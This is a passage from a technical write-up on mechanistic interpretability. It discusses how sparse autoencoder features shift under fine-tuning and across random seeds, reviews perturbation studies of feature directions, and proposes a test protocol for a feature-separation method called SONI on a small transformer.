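Reusing an old SAE causes similar problems across thousands of directions. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on four tasks and analyzed its activations with an SAE trained on the original model. After training on a logical reasoning task, the activations at layer 22 had an average cosine of 0.96 with the original ones, but the cosine between their SAE coefficients was only 0.56.

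Chopra takes this as evidence that fine-tuning changes the model's features much more than the raw activations suggest. The SAE may exaggerate the change, though. If an activation's length stays the same, a cosine of 0.96 means it has moved sideways by 28% of its length. That movement could push many weak coefficients across the SAE's thresholds, switching them on or off, without a comparable change in how the model uses its features.

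SAEs trained before fine-tuning sometimes still work well afterward. Tsatsos reviews work by Kissane and colleagues in which an SAE trained on the base version of Mistral-7B preserved 98.85% of the chat version's predictive performance, compared with 99.01% for an SAE trained on the chat version. But the same approach worked poorly for an early Gemma model. Neither good reconstruction nor accurate features guarantees the other. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) reports that in Gemma, reconstruction drifted strongly but feature-level test results worsened less. Adapting the SAE to the changed model repaired part of the damage.

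### Why SAEs trained with different seeds disagree

Training a new SAE after fine-tuning removes the mismatch but adds variation from the SAE's random initial weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random seed used to set those weights. For an SAE with 131,000 entries trained on Llama 3 8B, training runs with different seeds shared only 30% of the features. SAEs trained before and after fine-tuning could therefore learn different features even if the model had not changed.

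Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 layer. They counted a feature as recurring in another SAE if that SAE had a direction whose cosine similarity with it was at least 0.7. About 52% of features recurred in at least 95% of the other SAEs, while 10% recurred in at most 5%. The rarely recurring features mattered less for reconstruction and for predicting the next token, and they often responded to fragments of words or punctuation.

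They attribute the instability to features sharing a smaller space. If many features lie in one plane, different sets of directions can describe that plane about equally well, and the seed determines which set training finds. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, placing 20 of the features in a shared plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but a direction found for the 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time. This doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a language model has the same cause.

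The usual matching threshold, a cosine of 0.7, is also too loose for measuring separation. Two directions that just meet it are 46 degrees apart, so if one is orthogonal to the target, the other could still have an overlap of 0.71 with the target. Labelled examples are better for measuring overlap with a known companion, while SAEs are useful for finding companions that nobody thought to label.

### Does the network respond to the direction?

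A direction can describe the data well even if the network does not use it. Perturbation tests check whether the network uses a candidate direction by shifting an activation along it and along random directions, then comparing the resulting changes in later layers or in the output.

In *Activation Plateaus and Sensitive Directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) found that GPT-2's output barely changed when they pushed a real activation a short way in a random direction. In one example, this "activation plateau" lasted until they had rotated the activation by about 40 degrees. Artificial activations drawn from a normal distribution had no plateau. Pushing one real activation towards another changed the output sooner than pushing it in a random direction.

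Random directions drawn uniformly from the whole space had much less effect than random directions with the same mean and covariance as real activations. Using the uniform directions as the control could therefore make almost any realistic direction seem unusually effective.

The plateaus may occur because a network computing with overlapping features has to filter out interference. A random push changes many features slightly, and the network may suppress each small change. A push along one feature direction concentrates the change, so a smaller push would get past the filter. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested a more specific prediction, that if the network treats individual features specially, a push along one feature should have more effect than an equally large push split between two.

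They changed activations at layer 2 of Gemma 2 9B and measured the effect at the second-to-last layer. Each push rotated the activation a towards a direction d without changing its length:

a(α) = cos α · a + sin α · ‖a‖ · d,

where d has length 1 and is orthogonal to a. They used 30 short texts and found the angle α at which the median effect crossed a threshold. The threshold was half the smaller of the two maximum effects produced by the single directions.

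They then repeated the test with mixtures cos φ · d₁ + sin φ · d₂ and fitted an exponent p to

(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)ᵖ + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)ᵖ = 1,

where α₁ and α₂ are the threshold angles for the single directions. Dividing by their sines removes differences in how sensitive the network is to each direction alone. If p = 2, a mixture works as well as a single direction. If p is larger, the mixture needs a larger push.

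| Type of direction | Mean p | 95% interval | Median p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means for a concept | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 2.30 |
| Most active SAE features | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 2.19 |
| Directions optimised for a large effect | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 2.16 |
| Differences between random activations | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 2.02 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 1.97 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 2.02 |

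The concept directions included languages, programming languages, gender and wealth. Their exponent stayed above 2 in five other language models. It also stayed above 2 when the researchers changed the layers, the threshold or the measure of effect. It fell towards 2 as the researchers rotated the directions towards random ones.

The difference is consistent but small. If two directions have the same threshold angle, an equal mixture needs a push 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as either direction alone. At the median p of 2.30, the push is only about 5% larger. Poor estimates of the directions may partly explain why the difference is so small. In a toy model with known features, p was 3 to 3.4 for the true directions and 2.3 to 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them.

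An exponent above 2 matters because, at p = 2, the response has at most as many independent axes of sensitivity as the layer has dimensions, so it can't favour each of a larger number of features over their mixtures. But the result doesn't prove that the network corrects interference. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim note that the plateaus could reflect more general robustness, or a tendency to return activations to the region where they normally lie. Their preliminary searches for directions with a high p also found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

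### What filtering would mean for SONI

If later layers already remove small interference, an overlap of 0.03 may have almost no effect on the output, and eliminating it would help little. Larger overlaps could still matter, as could many small ones that add up. The perturbation study excluded concept pairs with an overlap of 0.1 or more, so it doesn't show how large an overlap must be to affect the output for the pairs SONI is meant to separate.

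Filtering might also help a deep network avoid the reorganisation that SONI is supposed to cause. A network with separate reading weights could learn to ignore movement along v while its features stay where they are. No one appears to have tested whether a transformer would do this.

A perturbation test could detect this. After fine-tuning, it would take a larger push along v to change the network's output, while re-estimated overlaps would be about the same as before. Erasure along v might then disrupt the network less, but steering along v would also become less effective.

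### Spurious connections between layers

Separating features at one layer doesn't separate them at every layer. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) examines two connected layers that both store overlapping features. The weights between the layers then connect features that have no useful relationship.

Suppose a network connects "mentions December" in one layer to "winter holidays" in the next with a strength of 1. In the first layer, "is in French" overlaps with "mentions December" by 0.3. In the second, "tax law" overlaps with "winter holidays" by 0.2. If the network reads every feature along its own direction, French text activates "winter holidays" at 0.3 and "tax law" at 0.06. Making "mentions December" orthogonal to "is in French" removes both effects. But "mentions December" still activates "tax law" at 0.2, because "tax law" and "winter holidays"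 still overlap in the second layer.

Olah and colleagues trained pairs of toy models with different seeds and compared their connections. In their first experiment, the useful connections tended to match between models, while the spurious ones varied independently. In a more complicated model with 128 features in 16 dimensions, useful and spurious connections overlapped in size, so discarding the smallest ones would not separate the two groups. Removing each connection and measuring the change in loss is a more principled test, but it is impractical for every pair of features in a large model. Olah and colleagues describe their results as preliminary and ask readers to give them low confidence.

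### A test protocol for a small transformer

The following proposed protocol would test SONI on a small language model such as Pythia-160M. Its sample sizes are starting points.

1. Choose a target, such as "mentions December", and about 20 companion features with labelled examples. Include pairs that overlap strongly but rarely occur together, pairs that often occur together, and some nearly orthogonal pairs. Record each pair's effective interference. Balance the examples so that each companion is equally common with and without the target, which keeps the companions out of the target's difference of means.

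2. Fine-tune at least five copies of the model in each of four ways: without noise, with SONI's noise along v, with noise along a random direction u, and with SONI's noise switched off whenever the target is active. Apply the noise in a middle layer. Take u from differences between random activations and make it orthogonal to v. In the random-direction runs, calculate the cosine with u and adjust the scale until the average squared noise matches SONI's. If the amount still depended on the cosine with v, training could reduce the noise by turning features away from v, and the control would repeat part of SONI.

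3. Re-estimate every direction in every copy, at the noised layer and all later ones, using new text. Make each estimate twice from separate halves of the examples to see how precise it is. Then measure how far the target has turned from v, how much the difference between its means has shrunk, and how much each companion overlaps with the new target direction. Compare the changes with those in the copies trained without noise. For companions found with SAEs, train several SAEs before and after fine-tuning and count only changes larger than the variation between seeds.

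4. Split the results by company. For each companion, compare inputs that contain only the target, only the companion, both or neither. No input will contain the target entirely alone, so also sort inputs by the cosine between the activation and the target direction. SONI should do best where this cosine is high. If the target shrinks or turns mainly in models trained on text where it has company, co-activation is the likely cause. Testing this requires additional fine-tuning runs on the two kinds of text, because all inputs pass through the same weights in any one model.

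5. Push activations along the new target direction, the companion directions and random directions with matched covariance. Compare the threshold angles with those before fine-tuning:

| Overlaps with the target | Effect of a push along the target | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller | About the same | The companions have turned away |
| About the same | Smaller | Later layers filter the direction |
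| Smaller | Smaller | The network has suppressed the target, or both changes have occurred |
| About the same | About the same | SONI has had little effect |

6. Erase the new target direction and, in a separate test, steer along it. Measure the change in next-token loss on text that depends on each companion, with and without the target present. The measures from the name-swapping experiments can show wider changes in the text. Compare edits that affect the target equally, since an edit that does nothing will also leave every companion unharmed. SONI passes if these edits do less damage to the companions than they do in both the no-noise and random-direction copies, without a meaningful rise in the model's ordinary loss before any edit.
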